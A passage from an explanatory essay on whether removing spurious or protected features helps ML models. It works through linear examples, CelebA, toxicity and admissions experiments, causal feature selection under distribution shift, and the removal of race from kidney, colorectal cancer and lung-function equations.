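*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with a linear model trained on only one example. The paper's example is abstract, so as an illustration, suppose the model predicts the cost of repairing a building from the number of broken windows, $z_1$, and broken doors, $z_2$. Each costs 2 to repair (in hundreds of dollars), so the true weights are [2, 2]. A third feature, $s$, is the length of the inspector's report, counted in pages above or below a standard form. Each broken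 window adds one page and each broken door adds $a$ pages, so $s = z_1 + a z_2$. An expert would call $s$ spurious because the length of a report doesn't cause repair costs.

The training example is a building with one broken window and no broken doors, so $z = [1, 0]$. Its report has one extra page and its repairs cost 2. Many sets of weights fit this example. The algorithm chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which resembles what happens when large networks train. Without the report's length, it gives windows a weight of 2 and doors a weight of 0. With the report's length, it gives windows and pages a weight of 1 each, because $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2$. The prediction is then

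$$z_1 + s = z_1 + (z_1 + a z_2) = 2z_1 + a z_2,$$

so the model acts as if its weights were [2, $a$]. For a building with one broken door, the true cost is 2. The model with the report's length predicts $a$, and the model without it predicts 0. Removal therefore raises the error whenever $a$ is closer to 2 than 0 is, which means any value between 0 and 4. If $a$ is 1, removal raises the squared error from 1 to 4. If $a$ is −1, removal lowers it from 9 to 4.

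With three features, the same removal can help some groups and hurt others. Roof leaks, $z_3$, also cost 2 each. Each broken door now adds two pages to the report, and each leak removes two, perhaps because roof damage has its own form. The training example is still one broken window. The model that uses the report's length has effective weights [2, 2, −2], and the model without it has [2, 0, 0].

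| Building | True cost | Prediction with $s$ | Prediction without $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broken window | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One broken door | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One roof leak | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The squared error for any building is $16z_3^2$ with the report's length and $4(z_2+z_3)^2$ without it. Removal hurts groups of buildings that vary mainly in their doors and helps groups that vary mainly in their roofs. (Khani and Liang's text has these two groups the wrong way round, but their weights imply this result.) Across a whole population, removal lowers the average error only if

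$$\mathbb{E}[z_2^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[z_2 z_3] < 3\,\mathbb{E}[z_3^2].$$

The general rule has the same form. Let $\theta$ be the true weights, $\beta$ the weights that produce the spurious feature, $w$ the weight that the model gives it, and $u$ the part of a new case that lies in directions the training data never covered. In those directions, a model without the feature assumes weights of zero, while a model with it assumes $w\beta$. Removal raises the error if

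$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[((\theta - w\beta)^\top u)^2\bigr] < \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\theta^\top u)^2\bigr].$$

An expert cannot check this condition by looking only at the feature and the label. Khani and Liang prove that, unless the two are exactly proportional, the same recorded values of both are compatible with one test set on which removing the feature helps and another on which it hurts. This holds even if the label and the spurious feature are statistically independent in the training and test data, or if completely different features determine each of them.

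In a Stanford AI Lab post, Khani separates this effect from two other reasons accuracy can fall after a feature is removed. The remaining features may be too noisy or incomplete to predict the label, in which case the developer needs better features. Or the removal may damage useful information, as when someone tries to erase every trace of gender from a photograph and blurs the sports equipment too. When accuracy falls because there is too little training data, the developer needs more varied data.

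### Accuracy gains and losses by group

Khani and Liang found similar effects in real data. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 examples from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to predict whether someone is wearing lipstick. The network also received a yes/no feature for earrings, which often go with lipstick. The table gives average accuracy over 50 runs.

| Group | Share of people | With the earrings feature | Without it |
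|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the feature lowered accuracy for the people who fit the pattern and raised it for those who did not. Overall accuracy fell by one point because about two thirds of the people fit the pattern.

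People who wear only one of the two items make up 32% of the data. Assuming accuracy within each group stayed the same, the model without the earrings feature would be more accurate overall if their share rose above about 40%, with the proportions among them and among everyone else unchanged. Under the same assumption, if all four groups were equally large, average accuracy would be 77.6% without the feature and 73.3% with it.

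An even smaller shift would be enough for removal to help in their experiment with pairs of handwritten digits. The network had to name the left digit, and its spurious feature was the label of the right digit, which matched the left one about 90% of the time. Removing this feature lowered accuracy on matching pairs from 96.6% to 94.8% and raised it on mismatched pairs from 53.4% to 64.1%, so removal would improve overall accuracy if the match rate fell below about 86%. The network still saw a picture of the right digit, a proxy for the removed label, which probably explains why it still did badly on mismatched pairs. The difference between the models with and without the feature shrank as the training set grew.

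The third experiment used a toxic comment detector trained on 500 labelled examples. The suspect features were 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese". Replacing them all with a neutral marker lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. The gap between the identity terms with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank from 70.1 to 28.4 points among toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points among harmless ones.

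The largest changes involved the word "gay". The corrected model's accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments that contained it but fell by 40 points on toxic ones. The labels make this result hard to judge. Khani and Liang found that some comments are toxic with one identity term but not with another, so the terms were not wholly spurious. They also found biased labels, such as a "toxic" label on a comment that merely said a user was gay. A model that classified that comment as harmless would lose accuracy.

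Removing a feature has a clearer advantage when the feature can change while everything else about the case stays the same. Khani and Liang gave each CelebA photograph whichever value of the earrings feature was worse for the network. Accuracy fell from 83.5% to 66.7%, whereas this change would not affect a network without the feature. For their linear models, they prove that the model with the spurious feature always has a higher error on this kind of test, because some value of the feature makes both models give the same prediction, and the worst value cannot give a lower error than that one.

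A developer can sometimes recover the lost accuracy with unlabelled cases. The model with the suspect feature first predicts their labels, and a new model without the feature then trains on both the real and predicted labels. On CelebA, this raised overall accuracy from 82.5% to 83.2% and kept accuracy at 58.7% for people who wore only earrings. In the linear theory, however, the new model makes the same predictions as the old one on ordinary cases. Changes in the removed feature no longer affect its predictions, but it keeps any wrong assumptions that the feature introduced. The method gave little benefit for toxic comments.

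### When the model moves to another spurious feature

The calculations so far involve one spurious feature, but a model often has several, and removing one can increase its reliance on another. In Khani and Liang's example, the true weights are again [2, 2, 2] and the training example is $z = [1, 0, 0]$, with a label of 2. There are two spurious features:

$$s_1 = z_1 - 3z_2, \qquad s_2 = z_1 - 3z_3.$$

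In the training example, $s_1$ and $s_2$ both equal 1. With both features available, the algorithm gives $z_1$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ a weight of 2/3 each, so the model's effective weights on $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are [2, −2, −2]. If an expert removes $s_2$, the weight of $s_1$ rises to 1 and the effective weights become [2, −3, 0]. The squared error for a case with one unit of $z_3$ falls from 16 to 4, but for a case with one unit of $z_2$ it rises from 16 to 25. Although the expert was right about $s_2$, removing it increased the error caused by $s_1$.

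The effect was smaller in the CelebA experiment, where hair colour was a second spurious feature. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy for people who wore only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%. The loss from setting the earrings feature to its worse value grew from 15.4 to 16.8 points.

*MiMu* (2025) reports the reverse effect in image classifiers. Networks relied heavily on misleading backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks. When the training images contained both clues, the networks relied less on the background and performed better than when the images contained only the misleading background. An expert who noticed the watermark first and removed it could therefore make the classifier worse, at least until someone removed the background clue too. If the explanation method is faithful, the explanation produced after the first correction should reveal the shift toward the background, so one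 round of removal is a poor basis for judging the whole process.

### The worst-case guarantee for causal features

If removing individual features is so unpredictable, an expert might prefer to keep only the causes of the outcome. A mathematical guarantee supports this choice. It rests on the assumption, which Nastl and Hardt describe, that the outcome has the same distribution given all its direct causes even when someone intervenes on other variables. In a linear model, let $\beta_j$ be the direct effect of feature $x_j$ on the outcome $y$, with zero for features that are not causes, and let $u$ be random noise. A model with weights $b_j$ then has the error

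$$y - \sum_j b_j x_j = \sum_j (\beta_j - b_j)\,x_j + u.$$

If every $b_j$ equals $\beta_j$, the only error left is the noise, however much the features shift. If any weight differs, a large enough shift can make the error arbitrarily large. The causal model is therefore the only linear model whose error stays bounded under every possible shift in the features.

The guarantee needs strong assumptions. The features must include all the direct causes of the outcome, and the expert must identify them correctly. The causes must produce the outcome in the same way in both places, and no hidden factor may affect both the features and the outcome. The training data must also be good enough to estimate the effects. The pneumonia case doesn't meet these assumptions because the records leave out treatment, so asthma could be a cause of death and still have a misleading weight.

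Even when the assumptions hold, the worst case may never occur, and preparing for it can increase error. Kostin and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of skin cancer. The outcome is the sum of two causes and noise. Two symptoms each equal the outcome plus noise, and all the noise terms have a variance of 1. In the new population, both causes and one of the symptoms shift upwards by $t$, while the mechanism behind the other symptom stays the same. The table gives the average squared error of models fitted to the old population. The last row follows from the same equations.

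| Features | General formula | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | $1/3 + t^2/9$ | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One cause | $2 + t^2$ | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |

The model with all four features averages three equally noisy estimates of the outcome: the sum of the two causes, the first symptom, and the second symptom. One of these estimates is wrong by $t$, so the average is wrong by $t/3$, which adds $t^2/9$ to the squared error.

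Removing the unstable symptom helps only when $t$ exceeds $\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 1.2. Removing both symptoms beats keeping everything only when $t$ exceeds about 2.4, and it always has twice the error of keeping the stable symptom. An expert who mistakenly removes a cause as well makes the model worse at every size of shift. Invariant causal prediction, an automatic method, can also drop a cause. It looks for sets of features with a stable relationship to the outcome and keeps only the features common to all of those sets. If the training data come from two populations that differ only in the first cause, the method keeps that cause and drops the other.

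Removing only the unstable symptom works best in this example, which fits Machlanski and colleagues' finding that some of Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks have stable non-causal features. But the expert would need to know which symptom will shift, and roughly by how much.

### Using a few labelled cases from the new population

A small labelled sample from the new population can make up for this missing knowledge. Kostin and colleagues showed this for two models, and their general result also applies when the expert proposes many sets of features.

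In linear regression, the new cases are enough to choose well when the gap in squared error between the best candidate and the others exceeds roughly

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{\text{number of labelled cases from the new population}}.$$

With ten candidates and a gap of 0.01, the developer needs about $\ln(10)/0.01 \approx 230$ labelled cases. The theory leaves out constant factors, so the real number could be several times larger or smaller. Even 1,000 candidates would raise the number only to about 690, so an expert who is unsure about a feature can propose sets both with and without it.

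The obvious method of picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases can need far more data. Its general guarantee requires a gap of about $\sqrt{\log(\text{candidates})/n}$ for $n$ cases, which would mean some 23,000 cases in the same example. Kostin and colleagues' procedure reaches the smaller number by discarding candidates gradually:

1. It splits the new cases in half and trains a model on the first half alone.
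2. It discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. If none remain, it returns the model from the first step.
3. It uses the second half to combine the remaining candidates into one predictor, discards those that are too far from it, and repeats this until nothing changes or no candidates remain.

The first two steps limit the damage from bad advice. If every proposed set is poor, the result is about as good as a model trained only on the new cases. If the best proposed set performs nearly as well as the best possible linear model, the procedure can find that set with far fewer cases than training from scratch would take.

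The guarantee requires a minimum number of new cases, plentiful old data, and limits on the values of the features and the outcome. Kostin and colleagues leave open whether the logarithm is necessary with more than two candidates. The result concerns predicted amounts and squared error, so the figure of 230 does not apply directly to a classifier's accuracy.

Large shifts make it easier to choose a feature set because they widen the gap between stable and unstable sets. In simulations of the skin-cancer example, four new cases were enough to choose well when the shift was very small or very large. At intermediate sizes, four were too few and eight did much better. In a test on real gene-activity data, however, no feature set passed a check for stability across the old data sources, so the researchers had to treat all 512 possible sets as candidates, with no causal knowledge to narrow them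 down.

### Why features that are not causes can help

The gene data contain many unmeasured influences, and hidden factors of this kind are the main explanation that Reddy and colleagues give for the success of non-causal features. A hidden factor $Z$ changes what a feature $X$ says about the outcome $Y$. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2025) writes this as

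$$P(Y \mid X) = \mathbb{E}_{P(Z \mid X)}\bigl[P(Y \mid X, Z)\bigr].$$

Even if the relationship among all three variables never changes, the left-hand side changes when $Z$ becomes more or less common.

Suppose that 80% of low-income households receive food stamps in places with generous rules and 40% in places with strict rules, but the data do not record which rules apply. If 75% of the low-income households in the training data live under generous rules, a model learns that 70% of low-income households receive food stamps. In a new region where only 25% live under generous rules, the true share is 50%, so the model overestimates it by 20 percentage points, even though income does affect whether a household receives food stamps.

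Suppose the model also has a feature for whether a household gets discounted bus fares. The discount has no effect on food stamps, but 90% of low-income households have it under generous rules and 10% under strict ones. The model learns to predict 79% for households with the discount and 50% for those without it. In the new region, where 30% have the discount, its average prediction is 59%, and its error falls from 20 points to 9. An expert who removed the bus fare feature as irrelevant would lose this improvement.

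The proxy helps only while it still tracks the hidden factor. If every household in the new region had cheap fares, the model would predict 79% for all of them and be wrong by 29 points, a larger error than that of the model without the feature.

Hidden factors can even reverse the direction of the effect a model learns. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rose with a feature within each population, but a linear model trained on all the populations together learned the opposite relationship. Three methods designed to find stable relationships also got the direction wrong. Adding a proxy for the hidden factor brought the model closer to the correct relationship.

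Reddy and colleagues prove that, when a hidden factor affects both the features and the outcome, good prediction requires learning relationships specific to each population. They also prove that a proxy with extra information about the outcome makes the relationship between features and outcome more stable. But the same proxy also makes the features themselves differ more between populations, which can cause new errors if the algorithm handles these differences badly.

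Their experiments reflect this drawback. Moving from strictly causal to arguably causal features raised average accuracy on shifted data by 1.8 to 6.9 points for all five training methods. Adding the remaining features helped only boosted trees and one other method, and it lowered Group DRO's accuracy by 1.2 points. The results don't support keeping every feature regardless of the algorithm.

*Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why boosted trees do well. It shows that boosting implicitly sorts cases into groups where the relationship between features and outcome is stable, then predicts well within each group. A suspicious feature may therefore help boosted trees but harm another model trained on the same data.

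### Conditions that favour removal

Removing a feature is most likely to help when the shift is large, the feature is unstable and adequate substitutes remain. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, describe a case that meets all three conditions. Their models predict how often one optimisation program will beat another on a given problem. Both programs look for the lowest value of a function, using only the order of the values they find. Stretching the scale of these values unevenly preserves their order, and therefore the winner, but changes many of the features that describe the problem.

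The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains, before and after such stretching.

| Features | Original problems | Stretched problems |
|---|---|---|
| All the usual features | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only those that stretching cannot change | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| The usual features, recalculated from ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Removing the unstable features nearly doubled the model's score after the shift, though it would have nearly halved the score without one. Replacing them with rank-based versions worked even better. Adding the rank-based features while keeping the unstable ones gave a score of at most 0.25, so adding better features was not enough without also removing the unstable ones.

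Theory suggests one reason a model may ignore a good substitute. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small neural network whose label depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Neither input predicts the label by itself, so the rule is harder to learn than a spurious feature that does. During training, the spurious feature eventually suppresses the real rule. This always happens when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. Removing the spurious feature could let the network learn the rule it would otherwise neglect.

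Tanaka and colleagues knew from the design of the programs which information was irrelevant. Most experts don't have this advantage. A doctor has no such proof that a symptom is unstable, but may know that the new hospital uses another scanner or records a test differently. The developer still has to measure, on cases from the new hospital, how much of the accuracy lost by removing a feature can be recovered from the remaining ones.

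## Does removing a feature make a classifier fairer?

Many people would call a lending model fair if it ignored each applicant's race and sex and any proxies for them. An expert who takes this view and finds such a feature in an explanation should remove it. Other people judge a model by whether its errors and decisions are comparable across groups, which may require using the protected attribute. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) uses "treatment parity" for a model that does not receive group membership as an input and "impact parity" for equal results, such as selecting the same share of each group (demographic parity).

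### The same score in two groups

Suppose a tax office uses a model to choose which returns to audit. 200 people, 100 in group A and 100 in group B, have the same values for every feature in the model except group membership. Sixty of those in A and 40 of those in B have underpaid. A model that doesn't use group membership gives each of the 200 people a 0.50 probability of having underpaid. If the office audits everyone above 0.45, it audits all 200, and 60% of its audits in group B are of people who paid correctly. A model that uses group membership gives people in A a probability of 0.60 and people in B a probability of 0.40, so the office audits only the 100 people in A.

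| Model | Wrongly audited, A / B | Underpayers missed, A / B | Correct decisions, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the group | 40 / 60 | 0 / 0 | 60 / 40 |
| With the group | 40 / 0 | 0 / 40 | 60 / 60 |

Using group membership as a feature raises worst-group accuracy from 40% to 60%. But among these 200 people, only the model without that feature satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, because it selects everyone for an audit. The model with the feature selects every honest taxpayer in A and none in B.

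The answer also depends on whether being selected is a burden or a benefit. If the model chose people for a cancer test, the 40 missed cases in B would be the main concern, and removing the group feature would help B.

### When the labels record biased decisions

The audit example assumes the labels are correct. Removing a feature is easier to justify when the labels record past discrimination. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women have the same test score, and 60 of each could do a job well. Past managers hired all 60 capable men but only 36 of the capable women. A model trained on these decisions with sex as a feature gives each man a 0.60 probability of being hired and each woman 0.36. With a threshold of 0.45, it recommends only the men. Without that feature, it gives everyone 0.48 and recommends them all.

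| Model | Agreement with past decisions | Agreement with true ability |
|---|---|---|
| With sex | 62% | 50% |
| Without sex | 48% | 60% |

As with the asthma correction in the pneumonia model, held-out records would count against removing sex, although removal improves the decisions.

Removing a feature spreads the bias over both groups without eliminating it. The model without sex gives everyone 0.48 when 0.60 would be right, so with a threshold of 0.50 it would recommend nobody. The women benefit only if the other features do not reveal their sex. Past choices can affect features as well as labels. In the electricity case, the number of fraud cases recorded in a zone depended partly on where the company had sent inspectors.

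### Models that infer the group from proxies

Lipton and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling 25% of the admitted women as rejected. A model trained on these labels without gender still admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The other features, such as country of origin and area of interest, predicted gender only a little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59.

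Some algorithms, which Lipton and colleagues call disparate learning processes, try to achieve both kinds of parity. They use group membership during training to bring the groups' selection rates closer together, but the finished model does not receive it. On the admissions data, one such method raised the ratio from 71.4% to 77.6%. It also rejected 43 students whom the unadjusted model would have admitted. Five of them were women, whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

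The reason is easier to see in an artificial hiring dataset. Past employers had hired on experience alone, and women averaged 5 years of experience while men averaged 11. Women also had longer hair. When the researchers trained a model to equalise men's and women's hiring rates without giving it sex as an input, it learned to favour long hair. It rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men who would not have qualified on experience alone.

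If the other features $x$ reveal the group $z$ completely, so that $z = g(x)$, any rule that uses the group has an equivalent that does not:

$$f(x,z) = f(x,g(x)).$$

If proxies fully reveal the group, deleting $z$ does not change which decisions are possible. When they reveal it only partly, a model that must equalise selection rates favours people who resemble the typical member of the disadvantaged group.

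Lipton and colleagues prove that, for given selection rates, the most accurate rule uses the group openly. It selects a person if

$$\Pr(y=1 \mid x,z) \ge t_z,$$

where the threshold $t_z$ may differ between groups. Each correct selection adds to accuracy, so the best way to fill a group's share is to choose its members with the highest probabilities. A rule without $z$ can equal this accuracy only if it makes the same decisions.

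They compared the approaches on five public datasets. The table gives the rate of positive predictions in the protected group as a percentage of the rate in the other group, so 100% means demographic parity. The separate thresholds have the same accuracy as the method in the middle column.

| Prediction (protected attribute) | Attribute removed | Trained for parity, attribute not an input | Separate thresholds |
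|---|---|---|---|
| High income (sex) | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to marketing (marital status) | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default (sex) | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaves (marital status) | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaves (marital status) | 49% | 84% | 100% |

Removing the attribute alone left a gap in every dataset. The results in the middle column come from one approximate algorithm. A better algorithm might do better, but it could not beat the best thresholds. The proof assumes that the developer knows the true probabilities. If the labels are biased, as in the hiring example, the most accurate rule would reproduce the bias within whatever selection rates the developer set. With separate thresholds, two people with the same probability can get different decisions, which supporters of treatment parity object to.

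### Whether the effect carries over to similar data

Removing a protected attribute may make a model fairer on one dataset but not on another. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested this with a program that estimates a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which, from a dataset. The data often do not show which of two linked features influences the other, as with gender and occupation in US census data. The program therefore generates artificial datasets from each possible version of the graph and searches for two datasets in which the same change to the features has different effects.

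The researchers measured fairness by the gap between two groups' true positive rates. Equality of these rates is one of the two conditions for equalized odds. The table shows how much the gap changed when they dropped the protected attribute, so negative numbers are improvements. The last column comes from logistic regression on pairs of artificial datasets in which the researchers also changed how common the outcome was.

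| Dataset (protected attribute) | Original data | Artificial data with a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Census income (sex) | −0.09 | −0.26 and +0.24 |
| Reoffending (race) | −0.05 | −0.02 and +0.09 |
| Bank marketing (age) | −0.03 | −0.06 and +0.12 |
| Law school (sex) | −0.03 | +0.01 and +0.03 |
| Student results (sex) | −0.02 | −0.01 and +0.01 |
| Heart disease (sex) | +0.05 | −0.02 and +0.16 |

Dropping the attribute narrowed the gap in five of the six original datasets, so the practice has some support. After the shift, dropping it could either narrow or widen the gap in five of the six. Because the program searches for extreme cases, these results show that the practice can fail but not how often it would. The causal graphs also assume no hidden factors.

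The results without a shift are harder to interpret. For the census data, the paper's text reports a fall of 0.13 in one artificial dataset and a rise of 0.09 in another, but the results table does not list these two figures together. For logistic regression, the table lists falls of 0.01 and 0.47. The larger fall came with a drop of 0.65 in the F1 score, which left the model nearly useless, and a classifier that selects almost nobody has almost no gap in true positive rates.

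The effect of removing other features was just as unpredictable. In one version of the census graph, dropping working hours and marital status widened the gap by 0.15, but in another, dropping any of the tested sets of features narrowed it. An expert who removes marital status as a proxy for sex can't tell from the feature's name whether the gap will widen or narrow.

### Measuring the effect of one feature

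A developer could instead remove each feature in turn, retrain the model and measure the change in fairness. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, propose a score for this purpose. It compares how prediction errors are distributed in two groups, and does not need a threshold for decisions. An applicant's error is the distance between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a person with a predicted 30% chance of denial who is denied a loan has an error of 0.7. The program ranks all errors from smallest to largest and adds up each group's share along the ranking. The score is

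$$\mathrm{RGF} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \bigl|\tilde E_g(t_k) - \tilde E_h(t_k)\bigr|}{\sum_k \bigl|L^c(t_k) - L(t_k)\bigr|}.$$

Here $\tilde E_g(t_k)$ is group $g$'s share of the total error up to position $k$, adjusted so that both groups' curves end at 1. $L$ and $L^c$ are running totals of everyone's errors, starting from the smallest and the largest error respectively. A score of 1 means the two groups' curves coincide. The fairness effect of a feature is the score after its removal minus the score before.

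Atif and Giudici applied the measure to 446,902 mortgage applications from New York State in 2017. The minority group made up 9.4% of applicants, and none of the four models received race as an input. Removing loan purpose raised the score more than removing any other feature, by 0.013 to 0.083 depending on the model, but it also lowered the AUC by 0.051 to 0.076.

However, unequal group sizes can distort the score. In a simulation with a minority of about 10%, the researchers added random noise to the minority's predictions. This roughly doubled the minority's average error under logistic regression, yet the score rose from 0.59 to 0.72, which would suggest a fairer model. They therefore also use a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to see what differences would arise by chance. Its statistic corrects for group size, and a lower value means a smaller difference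 between the groups. The table gives the score and then this statistic for the mortgage data.

| Model | All features | Without loan purpose | Without the area's minority population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.663 / 78.6 | 0.690 / 137.4 | 0.660 / 64.5 |
| Random forest | 0.671 / 19.4 | 0.754 / 40.9 | 0.655 / 12.5 |
| Boosted trees | 0.657 / 72.7 | 0.670 / 93.6 | 0.656 / 67.7 |
| Neural network | 0.656 / 70.3 | 0.673 / 90.0 | 0.658 / 71.8 |

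Atif and Giudici describe removing loan purpose as an improvement in fairness, but the corrected statistic worsened in all four models. Removing the area's minority population, an obvious proxy for race, had the opposite effect in three of the four, slightly lowering the score but improving the statistic. The two measures therefore disagree about whether each removal helped. In the reported results, the difference between the groups remained statistically significant after every removal, which supports the paper's broader conclusion that deleting features could not eliminate the disparity in these data.

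Atif and Giudici also cite Hurlin and colleagues, who found in work on credit scoring that removing a feature and retraining may not restore fairness, because correlated features take its place. Neutralising the feature in the existing model sometimes worked better, with little loss of accuracy. Editing a feature's curve in an additive model has a similar advantage over deleting its column from the data.

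### Race and kidney function

*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. Since 2019, medical societies have removed it from equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies kept it in their calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures because they judged that removing it would reduce accuracy too much for underserved groups.

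The kidney equation estimates how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood, mostly from creatinine, a waste product. Doctors apply thresholds to this estimate to diagnose kidney disease and refer patients for transplants. Black people have higher creatinine levels on average, so the older equations gave a Black patient a higher estimate of kidney function than another patient with the same creatinine level, age and sex. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) introduced replacements that leave race out.

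HealthDay's *Studies Evaluate Accuracy of eGFR Equations That Omit Race* (2021) reports that the older equation, which included race, overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 millilitres per minute (adjusted for body size) in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new equation based on creatinine tends to underestimate it in Black people and slightly overestimate it in others, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests. Removing race reversed the direction of the error for Black patients and made the estimates somewhat less accurate for everyone else.

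These errors affect diagnoses. Inker and colleagues found that the new creatinine equation raised the estimated prevalence of kidney disease among Black people and left it similar or lower among others. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) argues for keeping race and cites a projection that 5.51 million adults who are not Black would lose their diagnosis. Some of them may have kidneys healthy enough not to need treatment, so the projection doesn't measure how many would miss treatment they need.

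A better measurement can reduce the need to choose. Inker and colleagues also developed an equation that adds cystatin C, another substance in the blood. It was more accurate than new equations with either substance alone, and its errors differed less between Black participants and others. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, found that equations combining the two substances had an average bias of −1.8 units in both groups, although the estimate for Black participants was much less certain.

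The old equation had also delayed transplants for some Black patients. Patients start to accumulate waiting time when their kidney function is low enough, so overestimating it made these patients start later. Since January 2023, the US organ transplant network has required hospitals to backdate the waiting times of Black candidates whom the calculation had disadvantaged (OPTN, *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*).

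Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 transplant candidates and found that this backdating policy was associated with more transplants for Black candidates. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* reports that 21,119 people had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time by June 2025. But missing records limited the benefit. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital received extra waiting time, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results. The increase in transplants is evidence for backdating more than for the new equation alone, and backdating still depends on race to repair the harm done when the transplant network used race to estimate kidney function.

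### When race corrects for poorer data

Removing race can also hide differences in how well the other features predict an outcome. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studies a model that predicts whether someone will develop colorectal cancer within ten years. A family history of the disease normally increases the predicted risk, but doctors record it less reliably for Black patients. For these patients, "no known family history" may therefore mean only that nobody asked or that the patient did not know.

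Zink and colleagues used data on 77,836 adults, 69% of them Black. A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 among white participants but by only 0.98 among Black participants, so it was almost uninformative for Black participants. A model without race had to use one multiplier, 1.26, for everyone. The researchers compared it with a model that adjusted for race overall and could also weight family history differently in each group.

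| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| AUC, white participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

The model without race predicted too little risk for Black participants and too much for white participants. If a screening programme had invited the half with the highest predicted risk, removing race would have reduced the share of Black people invited. Black participants had about 72% of the cancers, so their share of invitations would have been too low without race and slightly too high with it. Removing race hardly changed the ranking within each group, as measured by AUC.

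Poor recording of family history probably explains only a small part of this shift. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer. If one in ten of these Black participants had an unrecorded family history that multiplied their odds by 1.74, the group's average odds would rise by only about 7%. Zink and colleagues expect other causes, such as unequal access to screening and care. They also warn that race adjustment may not improve predictions when the labels are biased, as in the hiring example.

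### Lung function and the purpose of a score

Removing race from a calculation can make the final score depend more on race, as lung tests show. A doctor compares the volume of air a patient breathes out with the volume expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older reference equations also used race, and predicted smaller volumes for Black patients. This made Black and white patients' scores similar on average, but it could hide disease if pollution or dangerous work had damaged many Black patients' lungs.

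The newer race-averaged equation has a single standard for everyone. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated where this standard lies between the old ones for Black and white adults:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{race-averaged} - \text{Black standard}}{\text{white standard} - \text{Black standard}} = 0.62$$

If the old standards were 3.5 and 4.0 litres, for example, the new one would be 3.81. Although the new standard leaves race out, using it for Black patients still means assuming that harmful social and environmental conditions caused 62% of the difference in lung function. An earlier estimate by Adibi and colleagues put the share at 26% for US adults, although a study can only count the conditions it measures.

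The better choice depends on how people use the lung-function score. Studies of symptoms and deaths support the race-averaged standard for medical care, because a given score then indicates a similar risk in Black and white patients. But for jobs that require a minimum lung function, such as firefighting, the same standard can exclude more Black applicants.

Accuracy doesn't show which standard is fairer either. The AUC for predicting death within ten years was 0.604 with the race-specific standard, 0.640 with the race-averaged one, and 0.787 with a deliberately absurd standard that set the same expected lung volume for everyone, regardless of age or height. The absurd standard probably did well because lung volume falls with age and older people are more likely to die.

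Researchers are also looking for the individual characteristics that race stands in for. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes selecting candidate variables, building models without race, and comparing them with race-adjusted models on both in-distribution and shifted data. An expert could use this to replace race with something more specific, much as the kidney researchers added cystatin C.

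### Legal limits

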